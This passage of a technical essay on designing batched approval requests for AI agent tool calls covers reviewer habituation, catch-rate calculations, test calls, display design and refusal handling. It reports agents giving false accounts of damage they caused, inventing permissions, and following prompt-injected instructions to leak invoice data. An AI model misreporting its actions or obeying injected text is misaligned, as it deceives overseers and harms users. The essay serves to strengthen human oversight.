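The experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to varying how much work one check covers. When people checked partway through a task, the average check took 38% less time than a single check at the end. One participant who could check only at the end said, "I don't know which step to check." Evidently, it is harder to review more work at once when each step builds on the last. A batch of tool calls should be somewhat easier to review, since the calls don't need each other's results. But people were checking finished work, so the experiment did not test whether they would refuse a dangerous action beforehand.

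Code review offers evidence about how people handle grouped changes over time. A *pull request* is a set of changes to a program that someone proposes together for acceptance. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share for which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. With each reviewer weighted equally, approval rose less, from 30.5% to 36.6%.

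Some of the rise may be justified if agents improved or reviewers learned which changes were safe. Reviews also took longer to arrive, which could mean that reviewers thought more or that the queue was longer. Still, the pattern doesn't support the hope that people stay equally critical when each decision covers more.

Several other experiments vary how a request presents an action. For example, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared four displays in a study of 80 people, but every participant made one decision per action.

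Instead of batching requests, products have mostly reduced interruptions through methods such as session-wide permission or automatic approval inside a sandbox. Wang and colleagues conclude that every such method in production either lets the agent do more without asking or depends on a correctly configured sandbox. Batching does neither, because the user still decides about specific calls, but the user may approve them without looking.

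### Bundled permissions on phones

Android phones provide a partial comparison because they have used both grouped and single permission requests. In older versions, a user installing an app saw all the permissions it requested and could accept them all or cancel the installation. Since Android 6.0, released in October 2015, apps have requested sensitive permissions separately while running, for example when the user first opens the camera in a messaging app.

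In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the old design with an internet survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during a given installation. Most also didn't understand what they were accepting, and only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) studied Android's newer runtime permission dialogs in *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*. They followed 157 people for six weeks and asked for their reasons right after they decided. Participants accepted 84% of requests.

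Comparing these two results can't isolate the effect of bundling, because one counts people who paid attention and the other counts refusals. The studies also took place years apart, and refusing was a much bigger sacrifice under the old design because it meant giving up the app.

Unlike a batch of tool calls, an installation screen lists broad abilities, such as reading the user's contacts, before the app has done anything. The user can't tell which contacts the app will read or when, whereas a batch of emails shows the actual recipients and text. In this respect the installation screen is more like a set of standing rules, which people also tend to make too broad.

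A phone permission covers more than one action, even when it is requested separately. Mendes, Brandão and colleagues note that once a user has answered, the phone usually grants later requests automatically. One tap on "allow" can therefore cover hundreds of uses of the microphone, whereas approving a batch of twelve emails covers only those twelve.

Batching, like the old design, asks for permission at a different moment from when the need arises. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) isolated this feature in a controlled experiment, reported in *Explanation Beats Context*. They had 473 people use mock-ups of 30 apps and collected about 1,800 decisions. Each app had four versions, which asked for a permission either when the app opened or when it needed the permission, with or without an explanation.

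People granted more permissions when the app asked at the moment of need than when it asked at the start, whether or not it explained why. Without an explanation, they also felt better about their decisions when asked at the moment of need. Explanations reduced this difference because they helped more with requests made at the start. This suggests that a harness that holds a call for a later batch should remind the user what the call is for.

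The experiment measured people's willingness to grant access and their own view of the decision, so it doesn't show whether they would spot a malicious request. Each request also covered only one permission. The phone studies are good evidence that people ignore broad bundles they can only accept or reject as a whole, but much weaker evidence about how people respond to a list of concrete actions.

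### When a batch of three breaks even

Without a direct test, a calculation can still show how far attention to each call could fall before batching did worse than single requests. The numbers here are illustrative and were not measured.

Suppose an agent makes 60 calls that need approval, and one is harmful. The harness can send 60 single requests or 20 batches of three. Either way, only one request contains the harmful call, so the chance of stopping it is the chance that the user refuses that request. Batching is therefore as safe as single requests if users are as likely to refuse a harmful batch as they are, on average, to refuse a harmful single request. The refusal rate doesn't need to be three times as high for a batch of three, because the other 19 batches contain no harmful calls.

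Anthropic's experiment supplies rough values. Assume that the catch rate falls in a straight line from 17% on the first request to 5% after 50 earlier requests, and then stays there. After *k* earlier requests it is, in percent:

*c*(*k*) = 17 − 0.24*k* for *k* ≤ 50, and *c*(*k*) = 5 for *k* > 50

If the harmful call is equally likely to be anywhere among the 60, users reviewing single requests catch it 10.1% of the time on average. Grouping the calls into 20 batches therefore works equally well if users catch the harmful call at the same rate when reviewing the batch that contains it.

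By the last of the 20 batches, the user has answered 19 earlier requests instead of as many as 59. If a batch of three calls were as easy to judge as a single call, the average catch rate over the batches would be 14.7%. The average for single requests is 10.1%, so batching does worse only if judging calls together lowers its rate by more than 31%. A user who read only two of the three calls in each batch, but judged those two as accurately as single calls, would catch the harmful one 9.8% of the time, slightly less often than with single requests.

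| Calls per request | Requests | Catch rate if grouping did not make judging harder | Loss that still breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10.1% | – |
| 3 | 20 | 14.7% | 31% |
| 6 | 10 | 15.9% | 37% |
| 60 | 1 | 17.0% | 41% |

Small batches provide most of the possible gain. Going from three calls per request to 60 raises the best possible catch rate by only 2.3 percentage points, but the user then has to find the harmful call among 60 instead of three. If large batches are harder to judge, as seems likely, a moderate size would be safer than the largest one the program allows. A harness could still pause the program only once and show the waiting calls in smaller groups, though answering each extra group might tire the user as another request would.

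Short jobs have less to gain from batching. For the meeting program's twelve emails, single requests would average 15.7% and one batch could reach at most 17.0%, so batching would do worse than single requests if it lost more than about 8% of that maximum. The saving in interruptions would be the same as before, but this small margin matters to anyone who chose batching mainly for safety.

The calculation behind these results assumes that people lose attention with each request they answer. They might instead lose it with each call they read, in which case 20 batches of three are nearly as tiring as 60 single requests. The same formula, with *k* counting earlier calls, then gives at most 10.3% for the batches, which leaves almost no room for any loss. Anthropic's data can't distinguish the two possibilities because each of its requests covered one command.

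*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes reviewers' attention as a finite pool, in which routine requests leave too little for the dangerous one. If each call uses up attention, filtering out harmless calls should work better than grouping calls, provided the filter doesn't remove the harmful one. Removing 40 harmless calls from the list of 60 would leave 20 single requests, which have an average catch rate of 14.7% under the original assumptions, and the user would judge only one call at a time.

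The answers users can give also affect how many harmful calls they stop. If they can only accept or refuse a whole batch of three calls, stopping one harmful call also stops the two good ones. A user who suspects one call but needs the other two may approve all three, which would lower the catch rate even if the user had read every line.

### Planting test requests

A team can check which assumptions fit its own users by planting harmless test calls among the real ones and counting how many people refuse them. Anthropic's experiment did this with paid testers, and a harness can do the same during ordinary work.

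For the meeting program, the harness might add a thirteenth email, which would send an agenda to an outside address. This email exists only as a line in the request. Whatever the user answers, the harness discards the email and then shows the user that it was a test. If the user refused the whole batch because of it, the harness requests approval again for the twelve real emails. The harness should mark test calls and check for that mark before running anything, so that a bug can't turn a test into a real action.

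The calls to plant should resemble the mistakes and attacks that the team fears. In *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Sabri proposes a set that includes an altered detail in an otherwise correct call, one action substituted for another, a side effect that the request leaves out, a misleading summary, and a swapped software component. Tests where the request hides the harm measure something different from tests where the harm is visible. If the request leaves out a side effect, even an attentive reader may have no way to notice it, and a low score then points to a fault in the request.

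Some cases are also too debatable to make good tests. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, they agreed only moderately about which were risky (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). A team could show its proposed tests to several colleagues and keep only the ones they would all refuse.

Sabri's framework also counts how often people flag clean requests, so that general suspicion isn't mistaken for skill at spotting harmful ones. Suppose one reviewer refuses 60% of test calls and 2% of real ones, while another refuses 60% of both. Their catch rates are equal, but the second reviewer's refusals give no information about which calls are harmful. A real call may occasionally be harmful, so a team should check some of the refusals of real calls before counting them as false alarms.

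Sabri proposes that, before approving a request, the user type a prediction of what the agent will do. Comparing the prediction with what the agent does shows whether the user understood the request, which a click on "approve" can't show. Typing a prediction takes time, so asking for one on every request would add to the burden that batching is meant to reduce. A team could ask for predictions on a small random sample of requests instead.

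Tests need many planted calls, because catch rates are low and chance has a big effect on small samples. If a team plants 30 calls and its users refuse none, the true catch rate could still be as high as about 10%. To compare single requests with batches, a team could assign each job to one format at random and plant the same kinds of call in both. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the team would need about 200 planted calls in each format if the catch rates were 10% and 20%, and nearly 700 if they were 10% and 15%. If ten people each saw two planted calls a week, the first comparison would take about 20 weeks and the second more than a year.

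Planting more test calls would measure the catch rate faster but could distort it. Real harmful calls are rare, and someone who sees a fake one every day may become more watchful than usual. That could be a benefit, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the tests continued. Users may also learn to recognise the tests, so the team has to keep changing them. The team should tell users in advance that the harness sometimes plants calls, but not when. Otherwise, the first unexplained test could make users distrust every later request.

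The team should count planted calls rather than requests, so that a batch with two tests counts twice. It should also record the size of each batch, each test's position in the batch, and how many requests and calls the user had already answered that day. With enough data, those last two counts would help show whether people tire with each request or with each call.

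## What a grouped request should show

Even an attentive user won't know to refuse a harmful call if the request gives no sign of the harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. In 158 of them, an agent had done actual damage, such as erasing a drive or overwriting source code. The rest demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness.

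Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of them, the approval request was uninformative in 31, and some reports had both problems. People post reports when something goes wrong, so the counts don't measure how often an uninformative request leads to damage. The two problems may be connected, because a user who can't tell what the requests mean has little reason to keep them turned on.

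The uninformative requests showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code the script contains, even though it looks like a routine installation step. Long commands can be just as hard to judge. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to replace one word in a file, its request showed a script that checked for the file, made the replacement and searched for the result. The request also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the agent can reach.

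Wang and colleagues found that products use their best displays for the least common requests. By default, Manus asked only whether to allow an action, and Claude Code showed the raw command. Products showed line-by-line changes for file edits and plain-language plans for plan approvals, but neither for the single-command requests that users see most.

A waiting call in a code action is easier to read than most shell commands, because it names one tool and its arguments are complete. But the arguments don't always show what is wrong with the call.

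### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has allowed emails to the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's rule.

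*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* uses the term *cumulative authorization failure* for a permitted action that completes something the user has forbidden. This can happen within one batch. In an example from the paper, a program shares a project folder with a contractor and moves a payroll file into that folder. A user might approve either call alone, but together they give the contractor the payroll. A batch at least puts both calls in one request, but if they are lines 3 and 27 of a long list, the user still has to notice that they are connected.

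The paper's approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, makes the connection for the user. It follows four design principles:

1. Restate what the user asked for. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the user doesn't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a record of the agent's calls, not from the agent's description of them.
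3. State the combined effect. In the invoice example, the screen reads, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that the call would send it to the auditor.
4. Make every claim checkable. The user can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen marks missing evidence as missing.

The screen doesn't label the action a violation. The user compares the effect with the restriction and decides.

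To write the statement, a monitor outside the agent's control tracks where each file came from. If the agent makes a file *z* from inputs *x₁* … *xₖ*, the monitor keeps at least the ancestry of every input:

ancestry(*z*) ⊇ ancestry(*x₁*) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(*xₖ*)

This rule is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it. Ancestry alone can't distinguish a file of totals from the forbidden file, because both come from the same invoice rows. The monitor therefore also records what each step did, such as selecting rows or adding them up.

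### Four displays compared

The researchers tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They assigned 20 people to each of four displays. Each person judged six legitimate and six harmful actions, for a total of 960 decisions.

The plain request showed only a short description of the action. The second display added the exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events to their consequence.

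| | Plain request | Exact arguments | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Showing the full log instead of the plain request cut harmful approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Organising the same facts in the ledger cut them by another 8.3 points, but this second reduction is uncertain. After statistical adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

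The ledger did not help with harm that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with the ledger, the same number as with the log. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

The fuller displays also take more time. Decisions took twice as long with the ledger as with the plain request, and participants rated the work as much more demanding. At 33 seconds each, twelve separate decisions would take more than six minutes. A batch should take less time, because the user reads the original instruction only once.

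Approving fewer legitimate calls could also be a large problem in ordinary use, where harmful calls are rare. If 10 of 1,000 calls were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, the ledger would stop about 3 more harmful calls than the plain request, but it would also block about 58 more legitimate ones. Real users would probably refuse fewer calls of both kinds, because half the actions in the study were harmful and participants had reason to be suspicious.

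### Faster checking and false confidence

Other research gives a reason to be careful about displays that seem to help. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants supervised Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, and tried to tell whether its results were correct.

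In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, which lists every step and summarises groups of steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's process, a short text that linked the agent's claims to screenshots, and a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The designs were tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants'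 explanations also suggest that the design mattered, because people who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the process looked reasonable.

In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full list of steps and compared the result with the original display. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the linked display, compared with 271 with the original. Correct judgements rose from 35 to 37 out of 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the linked display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

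In the ledger study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. One possible reason is that every statement about consequences in that study was correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met. The tasks also differed. People approved actions in advance in one study and checked finished answers in the other. Neither study compared true and false statements in the same display.

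### Three ways to show twelve emails

Suppose the meeting program has read its three agendas and is waiting to send the twelve emails. Eleven recipients work at the user's company, and Lee works for an outside agency. The simplest request is a flat list:

```
 1  ana@firm.example      Agenda: Budget   budget.txt
 2  ben@firm.example      Agenda: Budget   budget.txt
 3  carla@firm.example    Agenda: Budget   budget.txt
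 4  dev@firm.example      Agenda: Budget   budget.txt
 5  emma@firm.example     Agenda: Hiring   hiring.txt
 6  farid@firm.example    Agenda: Hiring   hiring.txt
 7  grace@firm.example    Agenda: Hiring   hiring.txt
 8  hugo@firm.example     Agenda: Hiring   hiring.txt
 9  ivan@firm.example     Agenda: Launch   launch.txt
10  jun@firm.example      Agenda: Launch   launch.txt
11  lee@agency.example    Agenda: Launch   launch.txt
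12  kim@firm.example      Agenda: Launch   launch.txt
```

Every recipient is there, but Lee's address is easy to miss on line 11. With 80 emails it would be easier still.

A summary such as "Send 3 files to 12 people" takes a second to read, but it would be the same if Lee were a stranger, if the agent had swapped two agendas, or if it had looked up the wrong day. It gives the user about as much information as the plain request in the ledger study, where people approved more than half of the harmful actions.

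A third option is to group the emails by effect and put exceptions first:

```
You asked: "Send out the agendas for tomorrow's meetings"
12 emails for meetings on Friday 12 June. Cannot be undone.

OUTSIDE THE COMPANY (1)
  Launch   launch.txt   lee@agency.example
           address from the calendar entry "Launch"

INSIDE THE COMPANY (11)
  Budget   budget.txt   Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev
  Hiring   hiring.txt   Emma, Farid, Grace, Hugo
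  Launch   launch.txt   Ivan, Jun, Kim
```

This is shorter because the emails about one meeting share a subject and a text. Each email has three arguments, so the flat list contains 36 values for the user to check. Grouping by meeting leaves 3 subjects, 3 texts and 12 recipients, or 18 values. For *m* meetings with *a* attendees each, the number falls from 3*ma* to 2*m* + *ma*. With ten meetings of eight people, the user would check 100 values instead of 240. Unlike the one-line summary, the grouped list keeps all the information, as long as the user can open each name to see the full address. Putting Lee first repeats one meeting's details, but the small repetition is worth it to make the exception visible.

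Singling out Lee in the grouped request implies that the other eleven emails are fine, but the harness has checked only whether each address belongs to the company. A mailing list for the whole company would pass that check. The harness could also flag mailing lists, people the user has never written to, and recipients who aren't in the calendar entry. But if every batch contains five exceptions, users will learn to ignore them.

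Exceptions also can't reveal a mistake that all twelve emails share. If the program looked up the wrong day, no email stands out. The top of the request therefore shows the date next to the user's own words, where the user can compare them.

None of the three displays shows what is in the agendas. If `budget.txt` contains a private note about a colleague's pay, the user will find it only by opening the file. Grouping makes checking more practical, since the user has three texts to open instead of twelve. The request could show each text's length and first few lines, with the full text one click away. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study asked for this kind of overview with details on demand.

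A request that shows only a name can also hide a mistake. If two people called Ben work at the company, the program may have picked the wrong one. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that when a customer search returned only the first match, the newest models acted as if no other customer matched. A user who saw only "Ben" could make the same mistake. The paper recommends that a search tool list the other matching records or check an identifying detail itself before an irreversible change. In the email request, the harness could show "Ben Ortiz, Finance (1 of 2 people named Ben)". Listing every match is less suitable when the records are private, because it reveals other customers' details to the agent.

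No published experiment seems to have compared these three ways of showing a batch. The ledger study supports showing exact arguments and the original instruction, and gives weaker support for grouping by consequence. The case for putting exceptions first is based on practitioners' reports that they look harder at unexpected requests.

### Who writes the summary

A harness can build the grouped request with ordinary code, or it can ask the model to describe what the program is about to do. The model's description would probably read better, but the model may fail to detect what it has done or may report it wrongly. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how an agent reacted to damage it had caused, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. These cases all went badly enough for someone to report them, so the rates in ordinary work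 should be much lower.

Even in ordinary work, models sometimes invent permissions. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined the summaries that agents write to hand over a long task when its history no longer fits in the model's context. For two openly available models, 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries contained a permission that the record didn't support. The check covered only summaries that a set of rules had flagged, so it may have missed some. An approval request is a different kind of text, but a similar error in one, such as a false claim that the user had already agreed to outside recipients, could persuade someone to approve a harmful call.

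An attacker can also exploit the model's explanation. SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from a security-training company, describes a finance assistant that reads a fake invoice and recommends urgent payment. A manager finds the explanation convincing and approves the transfer without checking the bank details. The guide recommends showing system-generated risk summaries rather than relying on the model's reasons.

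Ordinary code can produce everything in the grouped request for the twelve emails. It can count the calls, compare each address with the company's, and copy the user's instruction. If the harness tracks data through the program, it can also show that Lee's address came from the calendar. But code can't explain why the agent is doing something. A model could add a sentence about the purpose, which the harness should label as the agent's explanation and put below the facts. The harness should also display text from outside, such as meeting titles, as quoted data that nobody could mistake for its own text, because an attacker could name a meeting "Approved by IT".

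Shell commands need a different method. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that, like Flowsh, holds back a command's changes for approval. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent created, changed, deleted or renamed, and keeps or discards the result. The list comes from the filesystem, so it doesn't depend on the agent's description of what it did.

The researchers tried YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. After seeing the list of changes, the agent undid the damage in 8 tasks and accepted it as normal in the other three. In one of those three, a script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of deployment. If the same agent had written a summary for the user, it might well have reported a successful deployment, while the filesystem's list would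 show the deleted folder. The test involved no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many people would have caught the damage. YoloFS also can't undo a leak, so it requires approval before a command can read sensitive files.

Ordinary code can be wrong too. In a separate test, the ledger's monitor detected 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for 6. It also raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. When the researchers removed part of its records, it detected only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. Showing "source unknown" next to an attachment is therefore more honest than leaving the source out, and it lets the user see where to look.

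The harness should also be able to build the request without side effects. For instance, if previewing an email loads an image from a stranger's server, the harness has contacted that server before the user has approved the request.

### Splitting a batch by risk

Asking about a call separately is sometimes the best way to make it visible. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that users may click through some requests without thinking, which creates only an illusion of oversight. Asking separately about risky calls therefore helps only if users don't see such requests too often.

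Amazon Web Services gives more detailed advice in Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025). If an agent needs permission for several tools, the request shows one tool per page, and the user can allow or skip each. Irreversible actions need an extra step. In one example, a request to delete three databases names all three and warns that other services still use two of them. The guide also tells designers never to pre-select the approve button for a risky action, since pressing Enter by accident could confirm it. The guide offers no measurements of how well this advice works.

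It makes sense to split off a call when the user needs different information to judge it, or could reasonably give it a different answer. Lee's email may qualify, because the user might want to hold it back and send the other eleven. If the program also deleted the agenda files afterwards, the deletions would need their own request, because judging them depends on whether other copies exist, not on the recipients. Irreversibility alone is a poor rule for splitting. All twelve emails are irreversible, so the rule would either keep them together or bring back twelve requests.

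Each split adds an interruption. In the earlier calculation, users reviewing 20 batches caught at most 14.7% of harmful calls on average. Splitting four of the batches in two lowers that limit to 14.2%, and splitting all 20 lowers it to 12.3%. Occasional splits would therefore be worthwhile if people judged the separated calls even slightly better, but routine splitting would be worthwhile only if their judgment improved more.

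A monitor can reduce the number of splits by handling the clear cases itself. When the ledger's monitor blocked every action that it judged to be a violation or couldn't assess, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The researchers suggest sending the uncertain cases to a person instead of blocking them. Those cases are good candidates for a separate request.

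Splitting a batch can also hide the kind of harm the ledger was designed to show. In the payroll example, a harness that sorted calls only by effect would ask about sharing the folder, because that sends data out, but might move the file without asking, because a move is easy to reverse. The user would then approve sharing the folder without knowing that the payroll was about to be in it. Before splitting a batch, the harness should check which calls involve the same files, folders or recipients. It can keep those calls together, or state their combined effect in the request: "The contractor will be able to read payroll.xlsx."

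## Carrying out an approval, a refusal or an abort

A user who approves the twelve emails has agreed to the specific recipients and text in the request, so the harness must send exactly those messages. It must also handle cases where the user refuses some or all of them, or never answers.

### Running exactly what the user approved

*Trident* (2026) describes a strict version of this for agents whose next step depends on untrusted data, such as an email from a supplier. A reference monitor, which is ordinary code and not a language model, checks every call the agent proposes. The monitor first freezes the call by replacing each reference with its value. If the call needs approval, the request shows every argument, labelled as trusted or untrusted, and the user can open the complete frozen content.

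An approval permits that exact call once, so if the agent proposes the same call again, the monitor prompts the user again. Right before running an approved call, the monitor rechecks it against the administrator's policy, which the user can't override.

For a batch, the procedure would be:

1. Replace every variable in the waiting calls with its value, and store the calls.
2. Build the request from the stored calls.
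3. After the answer, check the approved calls against the current rules.
4. Mark each approval as used and run the stored call.

Because a request can be misleading about what will run, the harness should build it from the same stored calls that it later executes.

The harness has to freeze a file's contents as well as its name. An email is safe once the call includes the text of the agenda. But a tool that takes a file name, such as `send_file(to="Lee", path="launch.txt")`, opens the file only when it runs. If someone edits `launch.txt` while the user is deciding, Lee gets text the user never saw. The harness can prevent this by copying the file when it builds the request and sending the copy. It can also record a *hash*, a short code computed from the contents, and check that it still matches before sending.

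Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, can show the user a tool's arguments after the developer's own code has checked and possibly rewritten them. When the user approves, the framework runs that code again. Pydantic's *Deferred Tools* warns that if the code reads something that can change, like the time or an account balance, the tool can get different arguments from those the user approved. For instance, if the code turns "transfer everything" into the current balance, a user might approve a transfer of $400 and the tool might send $900.

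An approval covers only one attempt at a call. If a mail server accepts an email but the connection drops before it replies, the harness has no record of whether the email went out, and trying again could send it twice. Cloudflare's Code Mode marks each call as "executing" before it starts and as "applied" after recording the result. If the host crashes in between, a later clean-up marks the run as an error, and no approval can restart it. Someone can then check the sent folder before trying again.

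### Changes while the user decides

Stored calls stay the same, but the situation around them can change. If the user answers after lunch, someone may have cancelled the launch meeting or taken Lee off the list by then. The stored email would still match the request, but the user would no longer want to send it.

The harness can check for this by repeating the reads that the call depended on. For Lee's email, it looks up the calendar entry and reads `launch.txt` again. If the results are the same, it sends the email. If Lee is no longer in the calendar entry, it asks the user about that email again and sends the others. The repeated reads need no approval in this example, so they add a short delay but don't interrupt the user.

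Something can still change between the second check and the call. Some services close this gap by accepting a condition with the call, such as "delete this file only if it is still version 7". If a service doesn't accept conditions, the harness should at least run the second check immediately before the call.

By default, Code Mode instead reuses the recorded results when it replays the program, so the program continues with the calendar as it was before lunch. A developer can mark a read to run again on each replay. If the new result changes a later call, the replay no longer matches the log, and Code Mode ends the run with an error. This prevents a changed call from using an old approval, but a single change to the guest list can end the whole run after some emails have gone out.

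### Three ways to handle a refusal

Suppose the user refuses the email to Lee but is happy with the other eleven. In Mell and colleagues' Quasar, one answer covers the whole batch and a refusal ends the program, so nobody gets an email. This is easy to build and has a safety advantage, because the batch runs only as a complete set, as the model planned.

The drawback grows with the size of the batch. If users refuse each call with a probability of 3%, the share of requests that Claude Code users refuse, and each refusal is independent, a batch of *n* calls contains at least one refusal with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ:

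| Calls in the batch | Chance of at least one refusal |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9% |
| 12 | 31% |
| 33 | 63% |
| 80 | 91% |

Real refusals probably cluster, because one mistake, such as looking up the wrong day, can make every call in a batch wrong. The true figures for large batches would then be lower. Even so, the larger the batch, the more good calls a user loses by refusing a bad one.

The second choice is to refuse individual calls and let independent ones continue, so eleven emails go out. The harness has to block the refused call and every call that depends on its result. It also has to remove the refused call from the waiting list. Otherwise the approval loop would include it in the next request, because the call still has all its arguments.

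The third choice is to stop the program and return the refusal to the model, which writes a new plan. This works best when the refusal reveals a mistake that affects more than one call. If the user refuses because the meetings are on the wrong day, the model needs to write a new program with the right date, since dropping single emails wouldn't correct it. Starting over takes another response from the model and usually another approval request.

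A harness can combine the last two choices. In an example from Pydantic, a user asks an agent to delete one file, write to a second and clear a third. The write runs without approval, and the other two calls go into one approval request. The user approves the clearing and refuses the deletion, with the message "Deleting files is not allowed". The framework clears the third file and passes the message to the model, which tells the user what it did and didn't do.

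For a code action, the model also needs a record of what has already run. Pydantic's *Code Mode* explains that when a program fails because it has made too many calls, the error message lists each call that started, with its arguments and whether it returned, failed to finish or was refused. The list includes unfinished calls because a tool can make a change before it stops, but nothing prevents the model from repeating them in its next program.

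### A refused backup and an approved deletion

Letting independent calls continue is dangerous if the harness judges independence only by data. In the earlier backup program, the call that copies `report.doc` and the call that deletes the original share no results. If the user can answer each call separately and the harness runs them in order, there are four possible outcomes:

| Copy | Deletion | Copies left |
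|---|---|---|
| Approved | Approved | One, in the backup folder |
| Approved | Refused | Two |
| Refused | Refused | One, in the original place |
| Refused | Approved | None |

The last combination destroys the only copy, even though the user may have had a good reason for each answer. For example, they might refuse the copy because a contractor can read the backup folder, and approve the deletion because it looks like the tidying up they asked for.

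The model wrote the program for the case where both calls run. A batch of *n* calls has 2ⁿ possible combinations of approvals and refusals, or 4,096 for twelve calls, and neither the model nor the user is likely to have considered most of them.

To prevent this, the harness has to treat a refusal as a failure and block everything that was waiting for the refused call. Keeping calls in order is not enough. PopPy's cautious default makes the deletion wait for the copy, but the deletion still runs if the harness treats the refused copy as finished. Blocking the waiting calls saves the report, but it can block harmless calls too. If the developer has also left the email tool on that default, refusing the email to Lee blocks the later one to Kim.

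A more precise test is to treat two calls as linked if one changes or removes something the other uses. The deletion removes the file that the copy reads, so they are linked and the user must answer them together. The twelve emails change nothing that the others use, so the user can answer them separately.

This test depends on knowing what each tool reads or changes, and even then it misses some dependencies between calls. For example, a program might book a new hotel and cancel the old one. The two calls involve different hotels, but if the user refuses the booking and approves the cancellation, the traveller is left without a room.

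A cautious harness could therefore allow separate answers only when calls repeat the same action on different items and pass the test, as the emails do. For other batches, it could treat a refusal of one call as a refusal of the whole batch, or ask the user once more about the remaining calls: "You refused the backup. Delete report.doc anyway?" This extra question appears only after a refusal, so at a refusal rate of 3% per call, a batch of two would trigger it at most about 6% of the time.

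### Earlier rounds stay done

A refusal affects only calls that haven't run. In the meeting program this hardly matters, because the earlier rounds only read data. Other programs make changes in several rounds:

```python
room = book_room(time="10:00")
event = create_event(time="10:00", room=room)
send_email(to="Lee", body=event["link"])
```

Each call needs the result of the one before, so the user gets three requests if every call needs approval. If they refuse the third, the room booking and the calendar event remain, so stopping the program then leaves a meeting that one guest doesn't know about.

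Code Mode handles this with a separate rollback, which goes through the completed calls in reverse order and runs the undo function for each tool that has one. The order matters because the event refers to the room. Undoing the booking first would leave an event in a room that others could book.

Rollback can be incomplete. Code Mode skips tools that have no undo function and continues if an undo fails. It marks the run as rolled back if it has undone at least one call, so a harness should tell the user which changes remain instead of showing only that status. Rollback also covers only calls marked as applied in the log, so it could miss one that took effect just before a crash. It also can't reverse what other people may have done in the meantime, such as Lee booking a train after seeing the calendar event.

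*Staging* avoids some of these problems by preparing changes without making them final. Flowsh and YoloFS do this for files by keeping an agent's changes in a separate layer. Many services have something similar, such as email drafts, provisional bookings and database transactions. The agent can prepare everything and then ask the user to approve the step that makes it final. Staging still has effects, since a provisional booking stops others from using the room. Some services also don't offer staging.

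Putting irreversible calls last also limits the damage. In the hotel example, the program should make the new booking, preferably a refundable one, before it cancels the old one. If the booking fails or the user refuses it, the traveller still has a room. A harness can partly enforce this order by holding back irreversible calls until no reversible call can run, but a reversible call that needs the result of an irreversible one still has to run after it. Waiting also wastes more work if the user then refuses.

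### When nobody answers

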